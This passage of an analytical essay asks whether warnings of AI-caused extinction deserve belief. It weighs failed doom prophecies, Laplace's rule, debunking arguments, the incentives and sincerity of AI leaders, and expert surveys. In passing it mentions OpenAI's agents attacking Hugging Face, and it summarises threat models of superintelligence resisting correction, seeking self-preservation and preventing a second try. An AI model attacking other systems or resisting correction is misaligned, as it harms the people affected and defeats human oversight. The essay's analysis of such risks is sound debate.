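The most disputed part of Palladium's essay is its treatment of nuclear winter. In 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, where rain would not wash it out, and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests. The essay says that activist scientists invented nuclear winter models to frighten world leaders, and that these "have not held up well to empirical verification". It offers two pieces of evidence.

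During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells. Carl Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in Asia. The smoke stayed low, farming there was not disrupted, and Sagan later admitted that he had been wrong. However, separate oil fires are a poor model for a whole city burning at once.

The other is the Canadian wildfires of 2017, whose smoke did reach the stratosphere but cleared sooner than models predicted. But Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that sunlight heated the black carbon in the plume, which lifted the smoke from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months. Nuclear winter depends on the same mechanism. They attributed the smoke's lifetime, 40% shorter than a standard model predicted, to chemical reactions that destroyed its organic carbon. Wildfire smoke is mostly organic carbon, while soot from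 a burning city would contain a much larger share of black carbon.

Specialists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos led by Jon Reisner modelled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. But nuclear winter was predicted to follow a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one, so it doesn't belong on a list of failed prophecies.

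So only two of the five warnings, Baldwin's and Ehrlich's, have clearly been tested by events and proved wrong. Both men presented disaster as certain and underestimated how well people would adapt.

Writers also disagree about whether failed predictions do much to discourage belief in coming doom. The Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* quotes the critic Frank Kermode's remark that "Apocalypse can be disconfirmed without being discredited", and emphasizes how well belief in environmental doom survives when the doom doesn't arrive. Palladium argues that people lose interest after a few decades. These views are compatible if people give up particular scenarios but keep the general expectation, as Palladium says they did when the fear of pollution gave way to the fear of global warming.

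### What the record says about the odds

The simplest way to turn a record of failed predictions into a probability is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If *d* out of *n* earlier predictions of doom came true, the chance that the next one will is (*d* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Since none has come true so far, the chance is 1 / (*n* + 2).

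The rule starts from complete ignorance, treating every possible chance *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the chance of doom is *p* each time, the probability of getting through *n* predictions unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Weighting every value of *p* by that probability and taking the average gives

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1 / (*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The effect is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the record, one in which doom came and one in which it didn't.

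The argument then depends on which earlier cases we use for comparison, a set that statisticians call the reference class. Palladium's series includes eight popular dooms before AI, if we count interwar weapons, nuclear blast, fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming separately. But the three nuclear dooms all failed to happen for the same reason, that nobody fought a nuclear war, so it would be fairer to count them as one.

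| Reference class | Cases without doom | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium's series, nuclear war counted once | 6 | 1 in 8 |
| Palladium's series, counted separately | 8 | 1 in 10 |
| Ten predictions | 10 | 1 in 12 |
| A hundred predictions | 100 | 1 in 102 |
| A thousand, including religious ones | 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 |

The technological series is therefore a poor basis for dismissing Hubinger's "above 10%", because applying the rule to it gives odds of about 10%. To get down to 0.1%, a critic has to add hundreds of religious prophecies, and then explain why failed prophecies, such as those based on the Book of Daniel, are evidence about software.

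I wouldn't take comfort or alarm from any of these figures. The rule puts the chance of doom at one in two before a single prediction has been tested, which is absurd, and with only six or eight cases that starting point still largely determines the result. The failed prophecies are evidence, but a short record can't move anyone very far. Someone who starts at 1%, and holds that view as firmly as if it rested on a hundred cases, would move only from 1 in 100 to 1 in 110 after ten failed prophecies.

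The rule also assumes that the chance of doom stays the same from one prediction to the next, but Palladium itself accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time and that we are surely closer to disaster than people were in 1918.

### Survivors and averted disasters

Defenders of the warnings reply that if an earlier prophecy of extinction had come true, no one would be left to count it. People who look back will therefore always find an unbroken record of survival, whether humanity was safe all along or extremely lucky.

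This argument has some force, but survival is still evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. The argument also applies only to total extinction. If Ehrlich had been right, billions of people would have survived to see it. Most of the other predicted disasters would also have left many witnesses, so survivorship can't explain why they didn't happen.

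A better reply is that people averted some disasters by heeding the warning, so a warning can be right even if the disaster never arrives. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut back the gases. Scientists working for the UN now expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the agreement and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

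The philosopher Hans Jonas defended warnings like those of AI developers in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when a technology puts humanity's survival at stake, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one. He thought it would be deeply unjust to mock people who prophesied doom if the disaster never came, because they were trying to prevent it and their warnings may have helped.

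Jonas was right that a warning might have averted the disaster it predicted, but anyone can use this excuse. The organisers of the Harmonic Convergence also said that they had saved the world. To tell them apart from Molina and Rowland, we need evidence that the danger was real and that the response reduced it. With ozone, scientists measured both the hole and the fall in the gases that caused it. The evidence is less clear for the millennium bug. Programmers spent years repairing computers that stored the year as two digits, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but countries that had done much less to prepare also had few problems. Ehrlich can't use Jonas's defence at all, at least for his famine forecast, because he had said that no emergency programme could prevent the famine.

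Most of the AI warnings allow for the possibility that people will prevent the disaster. If companies slow down, improve their testing and nothing terrible happens, Amodei will be able to say that the warning worked, and his critics will say that there was never anything to worry about. Evaluators would need to have found dangerous behaviour in the models and shown that the new precautions stopped it to settle the dispute.

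Nearly every powerful technology has a frightening worst case, so a society that always followed Jonas's rule would give up many cures. The rule also offers no way to choose between two frightening forecasts, such as a race with China and a loss of control over AI.

### Whether AI belongs in the series

The remaining reply is that AI is too new to belong to any earlier class. The people who fear superintelligence expect it to have aims of its own and to resist correction. That would make it unlike anything in Palladium's series, such as a bomb, which doesn't choose its target, or a growing population, which doesn't try to stop anyone from producing more food.

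If AI were a new kind of danger, the comparison with older prophecies would be weaker, but the warners wouldn't be any better informed. Szilard's bomb was new too. And if people can choose which class of events to compare AI with, they can get almost any answer they like. For example, humans are the only case of a much more intelligent kind of creature appearing on earth, and their arrival went very badly for many other species. From that single case, Laplace's rule gives a two-in-three chance of doom next time. This estimate is just as unreliable as one based on counting failed prophecies.

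Ehrlich's prediction failed because he projected a trend forward and didn't allow for how farmers would respond. People who warn about AI could be making a similar mistake if they project the growth of its abilities and assume that safety research will stand still. The main difference is how much time people have to respond. Farmers had many harvests in which to improve their crops, and governments could watch the ozone hole for years while they phased out the gases. Yudkowsky argues that people would have to align a superintelligence correctly on the first try, because it would prevent a second. If he is right, people couldn't correct their mistakes over time, as they usually have with earlier threats. If AI systems fail in smaller, recoverable ways first, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, people will have some chance to learn.

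Palladium says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and it doesn't conclude that the AI warnings are false. It mainly objects that doomsayers leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". That was a reasonable complaint in April 2026. The attack on Hugging Face that summer was evidence against part of it, but didn't show that AI agents could kill everyone. A critic who has learned from Ehrlich's example should still ask for an argument that they could.

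## Whether a warning's motive or origin bears on its truth

Critics who explain the warnings as a sales pitch or a creed usually conclude that the warnings deserve less belief. People who think the leaders have soberly assessed the risk tend to reply that motives are irrelevant. A motive can't make a claim false, but it can make a person's assertion of the claim worthless as evidence.

### Explaining an error before finding one

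The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on its truth. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement (2002) imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. It doesn't follow that her position is wrong. If she had instead lost campaign donations by taking it, we might admire her courage, but it wouldn't follow that she was right. Likewise, admiration for Coxon's resignation doesn't show that Coxon was right.

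In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis named one version of this mistake Bulverism, after an imaginary man called Ezekiel Bulver. At five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone, since he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain how they became so silly. Lewis thought people should establish that a claim is wrong before explaining why someone believes it. If a man says he has a large bank balance and others suspect wishful thinking, they should check his accounts first and consider his psychology only if the sum is wrong. Lewis adds that Bulverists look for the causes of other people's beliefs but give reasons for their own (quoted by a reader under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017).

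Thelot's claim that AI warnings express ancient anxieties is Bulverism, because it explains the fear without first showing that AI is safe. Anyone who dismisses a sceptic as being in denial makes the same mistake.

But Lewis assumed that we can see the accounts. Suppose the man wants a loan and won't show the lender his bank statement. Then it makes sense to ask whether he would claim to be rich even if he weren't. The public is partly in the lender's position, because it can't see all of the AI companies' internal results. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) argues similarly that the psychological origins of belief in God would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible evidence for God, but that they matter when there isn't.

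### Debunking arguments

People often treat the existence of a belief as evidence that it is true. In Klement's example, someone feels sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but can't remember why. They probably read it in a newspaper, so they can trust the belief. The argument from insiders' fear works the same way: people who use unreleased models are frightened, and the best explanation is that they have seen something frightening. A critic can fairly reply that money or social pressure explains the fear better. This reply resembles the genetic fallacy, but the argument it answers was already about the belief's origin.

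Philosophers call this kind of reply a debunking argument. Against an AI leader, it goes like this:

1. The leader believes that AI could cause extinction because of some influence, such as a financial stake or a close-knit community.
2. That influence would have produced the belief whether or not AI could cause extinction.
3. So the fact that the leader believes it is no evidence that AI could cause extinction.

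If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but that doesn't show that AI is safe. Klement compares unreliable ways of forming beliefs to a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions and is right about half the time. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic would have to trace it to a process that produces many more false beliefs than true ones, and such processes are rare. A successful debunking argument only returns listeners to the estimate they would have had if the leader had said nothing.

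The premise that the leader would have held the belief anyway is the hardest to establish. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) describes a school music contest where the man sitting next to you says that Aksel played better than Kirsten. You then learn that he is Aksel's father, so you discount his opinion. Ballantyne points out that you would have less reason to discount it if the father were also a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. A critic therefore needs reason to think that an influence tends to bias such judgements and that it affects this person, and must know of nothing that offsets it.

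A father's bias has an obvious direction, whereas Amodei's and Altman's financial stakes could encourage either alarm or reassurance. If we don't know the direction of a bias, we should give the testimony less weight, but we have no reason to think the true risk is lower than the speaker says.

Timing can also rule out some influences. Alexander links to a record of Amodei debating the danger in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The companies' planned listings therefore can't explain how he came to take it seriously, though they might help explain why he still does. Yudkowsky also took part in the debate, so the record doesn't rule out the influence of a community.

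Asking the leaders whether they are biased won't help much. Ballantyne reviews psychological research showing that people look for bias in their own thoughts, where they usually can't detect it, and conclude that they are free of it. He compares them to a pilot above 10,000 feet who may be short of oxygen. Her fuel calculations will seem correct to her even if they are wrong, so she needs an oxygen detector. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who wrote that he was simply scared, can't tell by introspection whether his fear is well founded.

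The same research also gives the critics reason to doubt their own judgment. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq saw self-interest as a bigger influence on him than students who agreed did. People who already think AI is harmless will probably be more suspicious of its developers' motives than the evidence warrants.

### How much a suspect warning is worth

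Usually an influence only makes a warning more likely, without guaranteeing it. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to work out how much a statement from an unreliable source is worth. The listener compares how probable the statement would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and

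odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio.

If the ratio is one, the warning makes no difference, and the debunking argument succeeds completely.

Suppose, for illustration, that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, meaning that AI will cause a catastrophe unless people take serious precautions. (This isn't a p(doom), because people may avert a real danger.) Suppose also that a leader whose company might benefit would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the leader warns in 80 of them. The leader also warns in 540 of the other 900. The danger is therefore real in 80 of the 620 cases with a warning, or about 13%.

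The listener would have learned more from the leader's silence, which would have cut the estimate to about 5%.

Now suppose the speaker stands to lose money or a career by warning, and would warn with probability 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. The warning then comes in 50 of the dangerous cases and 45 of the safe ones, so the estimate rises to about 53%. This speaker is less likely than the leader to warn of a real danger, but the warning is much better evidence because this speaker so rarely gives a false alarm.

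The 0.05 has to include sincere mistakes as well as lies. Someone who gives up a fortune to warn people is probably not lying, but could still be wrong. If alarm spreads easily within a community, its members might resign over a danger that doesn't exist. Raising the 0.05 to 0.3 to allow for this would lower the estimate from 53% to about 16%. Accusing the warners of belonging to an apocalyptic movement is therefore a more serious challenge to costly warnings than accusing them of greed.

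Hahn and colleagues also show that a partly reliable source can change a listener's belief only by a limited amount, however dramatic its report. Suppose OpenAI announces an internal result that would prove the danger if it were genuine. The company is certain to make the announcement if the danger is real, but the listener thinks there is a 40% chance it would do so even if there is no danger. A listener who had thought the danger 10% likely can raise that estimate only to about 22%. A more shocking announcement from the same company wouldn't raise it further, but confirmation by outside evaluators could.

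Ordinary people seem to reason in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students in Wales short dialogues in which, for example, one person argued that a drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The person had read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Students rated the arguments stronger when there was more evidence, and the extra evidence made a bigger difference when the source was reliable.

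### Sceptics with something to sell

People who say AI is safe can have a stake in the answer too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Venture capitalists such as Andreessen and Sacks could lose money if strict rules slow the industry. A rival developer may want customers to think Anthropic's caution is unnecessary. If Amodei's interests are a reason to discount his warnings, the same reasoning applies to these people's reassurances.

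The table applies the same calculation to both sides, again with illustrative numbers and a starting estimate of 10%.

| Speaker and statement | Probability if danger is real | Probability if it isn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who may gain by warning, warns | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Person who loses by warning, warns | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |
| Investor in AI, says it is safe | 0.7 | 0.9 | 8% |
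| AI safety campaigner, says it is safe | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1% |

Like the leader's warning, the investor's reassurance barely changes the estimate. A campaigner who decided that AI was safe would be much more persuasive, because campaigners have a stake in AI being dangerous. Alexander is right that people who left AI companies to campaign against the danger no longer depend on those companies, but their new work and reputations may depend on the danger being real, so they aren't disinterested either.

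Guerrero asks in *Living with Ignorance* whether our situation is hopeless if all the experts may be biased or have interests that differ from ours. It isn't if we can still examine their arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into premises. Of the guests' 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about current facts.

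LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now, and both think extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. He also expects countermeasures, such as personal AI assistants that block attempts to manipulate their owners. Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine. He thinks extraordinarily complex software would have to run for a century or more without a bug, and that people would get no second chance.

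Koçak and colleagues trace this disagreement to questions such as how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. New evidence could help answer both questions, regardless of how much LeCun's company is worth. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

### Many voices from one circle

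*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) explains why a count of supporters can mislead, which matters because people often answer doubts about one warner by saying that many others agree. A guru's devoted followers will repeat whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's opinion. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if they all got it from the same source.

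If ten leaders, each as suspect as the one in the example, gave independent warnings, the likelihood ratios would multiply and raise the estimate from 10% to about 66%, more than the single costly warning did. If nine of the ten repeated the first, the estimate would stay at 13%. If all ten reached their views separately but shared a financial reason to warn, their warnings still wouldn't be independent, because the same incentive could produce all ten false alarms.

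David Coady replies to Goldman in *When experts disagree* (2006) that an opinion can add something even if it isn't independent. There is good reason to agree, since a colleague who sees the same test results as you, and would have objected if you had misread them, adds something by agreeing. So it matters whether people would have spoken up if the warning had been wrong.

Hubinger, Marks and Coxon have all worked at Anthropic, where they could have seen some of the same evidence and absorbed the same fears, so their warnings aren't three independent pieces of evidence. But people in this circle don't simply repeat one another. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, didn't put odds on extinction. The 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, is better evidence of independent concern, although the respondents may also have read the same papers and news stories. Agreement among investors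 who reassure one another that AI is safe isn't independent evidence either.

### What the remaining evidence has to answer

Evidence about the leaders can help to show how likely they would have been to warn if the danger weren't real. It can also help to show whether they are behaving responsibly if they are right. The main questions are these:

- Do the leaders believe what they say, or would they issue the same warnings if they privately thought AI was safe?
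- If they do believe it, can that justify building the technology?
- Do their companies accept the costs and limits that such a danger would call for?
- Do the warners change their estimates when predictions fail or new evidence arrives, or would they be just as alarmed whatever happened?

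## Whether the leaders believe what they say

What the leaders said early on or in private is better evidence of their sincerity than anything they said on stage in 2026. Someone who thought AI was safe would have had little reason to warn about it before running an AI company, or to keep up the pretence among colleagues. The evidence that Amodei is sincere is good, while the evidence for Altman is much more mixed.

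### Before there was money in it

| Person | Early warning | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2008: a thesis on superintelligent machines | Doctoral student |
| Amodei | October 2013: a debate with Yudkowsky | Postdoctoral researcher in biophysics |
| Musk | August 2014: AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | Head of Tesla and SpaceX, early investor in DeepMind |
| Altman | February 2015: a blog post on the greatest threat to humanity | President of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups |

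Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis in 2010, ended his thesis by arguing that careful preparation might avert a disaster. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely AI was to wipe people out, he said the chance might be 5% or 50% in the period soon after human-level AI, and that nobody had a good estimate.

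DeepMind was a tiny company with nothing to sell in 2011, so he wasn't trying to impress customers. But it needed investors, and there was already a small financial incentive to take superintelligence seriously, since two of its first investors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both gave money to Yudkowsky's institute.

Alexander's claim that the leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had AI companies isn't quite true of Amodei. In the transcript of a meeting about the strategy of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, Amodei spends most of his time arguing that Yudkowsky is too worried (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013).

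Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, and later covers the universe with smiley faces because that produces more smiles. Amodei thought this would be a very strangely written AI. He suggested that many systems capable of ending the world might misunderstand the world first and so never become a threat. He doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody could see exactly how parts of it worked. He and Steinhardt thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions.

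Still, Amodei treated the danger as a real problem for engineers. When Yudkowsky said that an AI rewriting itself could make an error that distorted its future purpose, Amodei replied, "Right, clearly." He also agreed that checking a general AI would be much harder than checking a Mars rover.

The transcript is better evidence of sincerity than Alexander's version of it. Someone using extinction as a sales pitch would have had no reason to work out in 2013 which parts of the argument he rejected. Amodei still rejected some of them in January 2026, when he wrote that power-seeking was not inevitable. He has also become more worried, particularly about how hard it is to tell what is happening inside a model, which his company has spent years trying to do.

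By 2017 Amodei was working at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours*, in an interview that Alexander quotes, that he worked mainly on safety, in a team of himself and Christiano that a third person was about to join. He worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He was asking for roughly the same thing in September 2026.

Altman's early posts are weaker evidence than they look. The first called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and the second, a week later, asked governments to regulate it. Altman had no AI company then, but within three months he was proposing to start one. He also thanked several people for reading drafts, including Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, who were three of the five people at the 2013 meeting. Altman's alarm and Amodei's therefore should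 not count as independent discoveries.

In June 2015, Altman told an audience that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build some great companies first. He was presumably joking, but Amodei seems unlikely to make the same joke.

Musk had invested in DeepMind, and said he did so to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI safe. The gift was a small part of his fortune, but it gave him no stake in any AI product. He had no AI company of his own until 2023, when he founded xAI in the same month that he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

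### What they said in private

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached jury selection in Oakland in April 2026 (Fortune), made many of the founders' emails public. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

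The email was private, but Altman was hoping for Musk's support, and Musk had spent the past year saying publicly that AI frightened him. An ambitious investor with no fear of AI might therefore have written the same thing.

An email from September 2017 is more revealing, because Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders of OpenAI, risked offending people they needed by sending it. They told Musk that the company's proposed structure could let him become a dictator if the company built human-level AI. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive, and asked whether AI was truly his main motivation. They would hardly have argued about dictatorship in private if they had thought AI was ordinary software. However, the fear they described was that one person would control AI, not that AI would kill everyone.

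The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of OpenAI gives the best evidence of how Amodei behaved in private. In a passage that Alexander quotes, the magazine reports that in 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how OpenAI might avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by building a coalition of AI labs that would work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

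Amodei was spending effort internally on a plan that, as far as Brockman could see, wouldn't help the company win. That is hard to explain if Amodei saw the danger as a marketing device. But he had hired Hedley, who was recalling events from about nine years earlier.

The same investigation gives reasons to doubt Altman's word. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by OpenAI staff, among them Sutskever and Amodei, that set out what the New Yorker called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Both men later founded rival companies, so they aren't neutral witnesses. If they were right about him, both his warnings and his reassurances are poor evidence of what he believes.

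Axios quoted Coxon's claim that executives express more fear in private than in the press. This claim is harder to weigh, because he named nobody and had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have heard few executives speak freely. But he was resigning in protest, and if he had found that executives privately dismissed the danger, he would have had good reason to say so publicly. An employee at a leading AI company, who had discussed the risk in private with "basically everyone relevant", had earlier told a journalist that it was usually "quite a genuine concern".

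### Altman's changes of tone

Altman has sounded frightened, then cheerful, then frightened again. In January 2023 he said that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us", and in May he signed the statement on extinction. By November he no longer thought everyone would go extinct. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, the only harm he specified was disruption to jobs. When Fox News asked him what would happen if AI decided to take over, he said that the internet was already smarter than any individual and that society was good at dealing with such things. In 2026 he was calling for a slowdown.

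Altman's commercial position explains his cheerful period better than the evidence about AI does. By late 2023 OpenAI had become a large business that needed investors and was trying to avoid strict regulation. He could have changed his mind for good reasons, since millions of people had used ChatGPT without any catastrophe and its models mostly did what users asked. But his earlier fear was about superintelligence, and a chatbot that does what users ask is very little evidence about that. Nobody had worked out how to align a superintelligence between May and November.

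It is harder to tell whether his renewed fear is sincere. It followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents on another company, which ought to worry him but was also embarrassing enough that any chief executive would want to sound concerned. On 12 September, Fortune reported that he had confirmed OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because with so much concern about AI safety it would be an "ill-advised moment". Postponing a listing has disadvantages, and someone who was only using fear to raise the share price would not normally give it as a reason not to sell shares. But a company can postpone a listing for several reasons and announce the most flattering one.

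Amodei also sounded more cheerful as Anthropic grew, most obviously in *Machines of Loving Grace*. But he didn't say in the essay that the danger had gone away, and he wrote it partly in response to his reputation as a doomer. He changed his emphasis, which is easier to reconcile with a steady belief in the danger than Altman's change of forecast.

### What leaving cost

People who give up money to issue a warning are less likely to be lying. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise never to criticise the company. Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million in equity, but OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' shares after journalists exposed it. Kokotajlo didn't know that would happen when he refused, so his decision is as good a sign of sincerity as if he had lost the money.

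Alexander writes that Coxon was also "likely giving up millions of dollars in equity". Axios' *Scoop* had reported that he quit before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gave up money he would have earned by staying, though the amount is a guess. He was 27 and could expect to find other well-paid work. Still, if he wanted attention, leaving just before Anthropic's planned share listing was an expensive way to get it.

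Hinton gave up the least by leaving Google. He was 75, had sold his company to Google for $44 million a decade earlier, and gave his age as one of his reasons for leaving. But he also said that a part of him regretted his life's work. Scientists seldom say that about research that made them famous, and Hinton had nothing obvious to gain by it.

These people complained that their employers were doing too little about a danger that everyone there talked about. None of them left because they had discovered that the warnings were an act. But their resignations are much better evidence of their own beliefs than of their chief executives' beliefs.

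### People without a company to sell

Alexander uses Hinton and Bengio to show that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, and writes that neither "was affiliated with a major AI company". But Hinton worked at Google for ten years, until 2023, as Alexander mentions a few lines earlier. Hinton has been free to say what he likes since leaving, but he changed his mind during his last months there, so he didn't reach his view outside the industry.

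Alexander also lists Christiano among the people who left OpenAI to work on the danger. That was true in 2021, but Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, a month before Alexander's essay.

Bengio is a better example. He has spent his career at the University of Montreal and turned to warning about AI in 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of doom as 20%, close to those of Hinton and Amodei. He has some stake in the issue, because he now leads a nonprofit that develops safer AI and needs donors who share his concern. But he could have earned far more at almost any AI company.

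LeCun appears in the same list at less than 0.01%. He profits if people believe him, because strict rules could hurt his company. The company is also betting that today's language models are a dead end, so he profits if people believe that too. But he was calling fears of AI takeover ridiculous long before he founded it. If Amodei's remarks in 2013 are a reason to think he is sincere, LeCun's consistency is a reason to think the same of him. It is a slightly weaker reason because he spent years at Meta, which also stood to lose from such fears.

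### What researchers say when somebody asks them

Surveys show how unusual Altman's stated belief is, but not whether he holds it. If hardly anyone outside the companies shared it, a sales motive would look more likely.

The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and paid those who took part. About 15%, or 2,778 people, replied, according to its *FAQ*. The survey software randomly assigned them different versions of the questions. One version asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in some equally lasting and serious way.

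*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer to that question of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

In the 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority and, by Alexander's account, over half put the risk at 10% or more. In 2023, 51% had already done so in response to one version of the question, so the apparent rise in concern may be small or may come from a difference in wording.

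| Group | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | At least 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

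These figures refute the claim that only people with AI to sell are worried. They don't support Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as the companies, since Amodei's estimate was 25% and a typical researcher's is 5 or 10%. The leaders may be counting a wider range of disasters, but on these figures they sound more worried than researchers as a whole.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that surveys asking researchers for a probability of extinction promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Critics are right that wording matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that different phrasings of the same question have produced substantially different answers in expert surveys, though mostly to questions about dates. AI Impacts tried several phrasings of the extinction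 question, and the medians were all 5% or 10%.

Worried researchers might also have been more likely to reply. To test this, AI Impacts looked only at people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so an excess of worried respondents did not produce the result. But these people had hardly thought about the question, so their answers were probably not careful estimates. Some may have chosen 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows".

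Researchers also give a different impression when they aren't asked about extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which thousands of them wrote about AI in their own words. The person who sorted most of the answers found that their worries were more varied and more immediate than extinction. The two results are compatible, because researchers can see some chance of extinction without it being the first worry they name.

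For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning to find the beliefs behind the disagreement, and got 111 responses. Respondents tended either to see future AI as a tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved, or to expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought that such risks were generally overstated.

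The least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety ideas. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the older argument about power-seeking that Amodei rejects. Field suggests explaining the ideas better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about them, so the link doesn't show that learning the arguments would change a sceptic's mind. Most of the safety researchers in the sample, about ten people, came from a fellowship that Field belonged to.

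The lowest estimates come from people who are good at forecasting in general. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 specialists in various threats to humanity. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but the AI specialists' final estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

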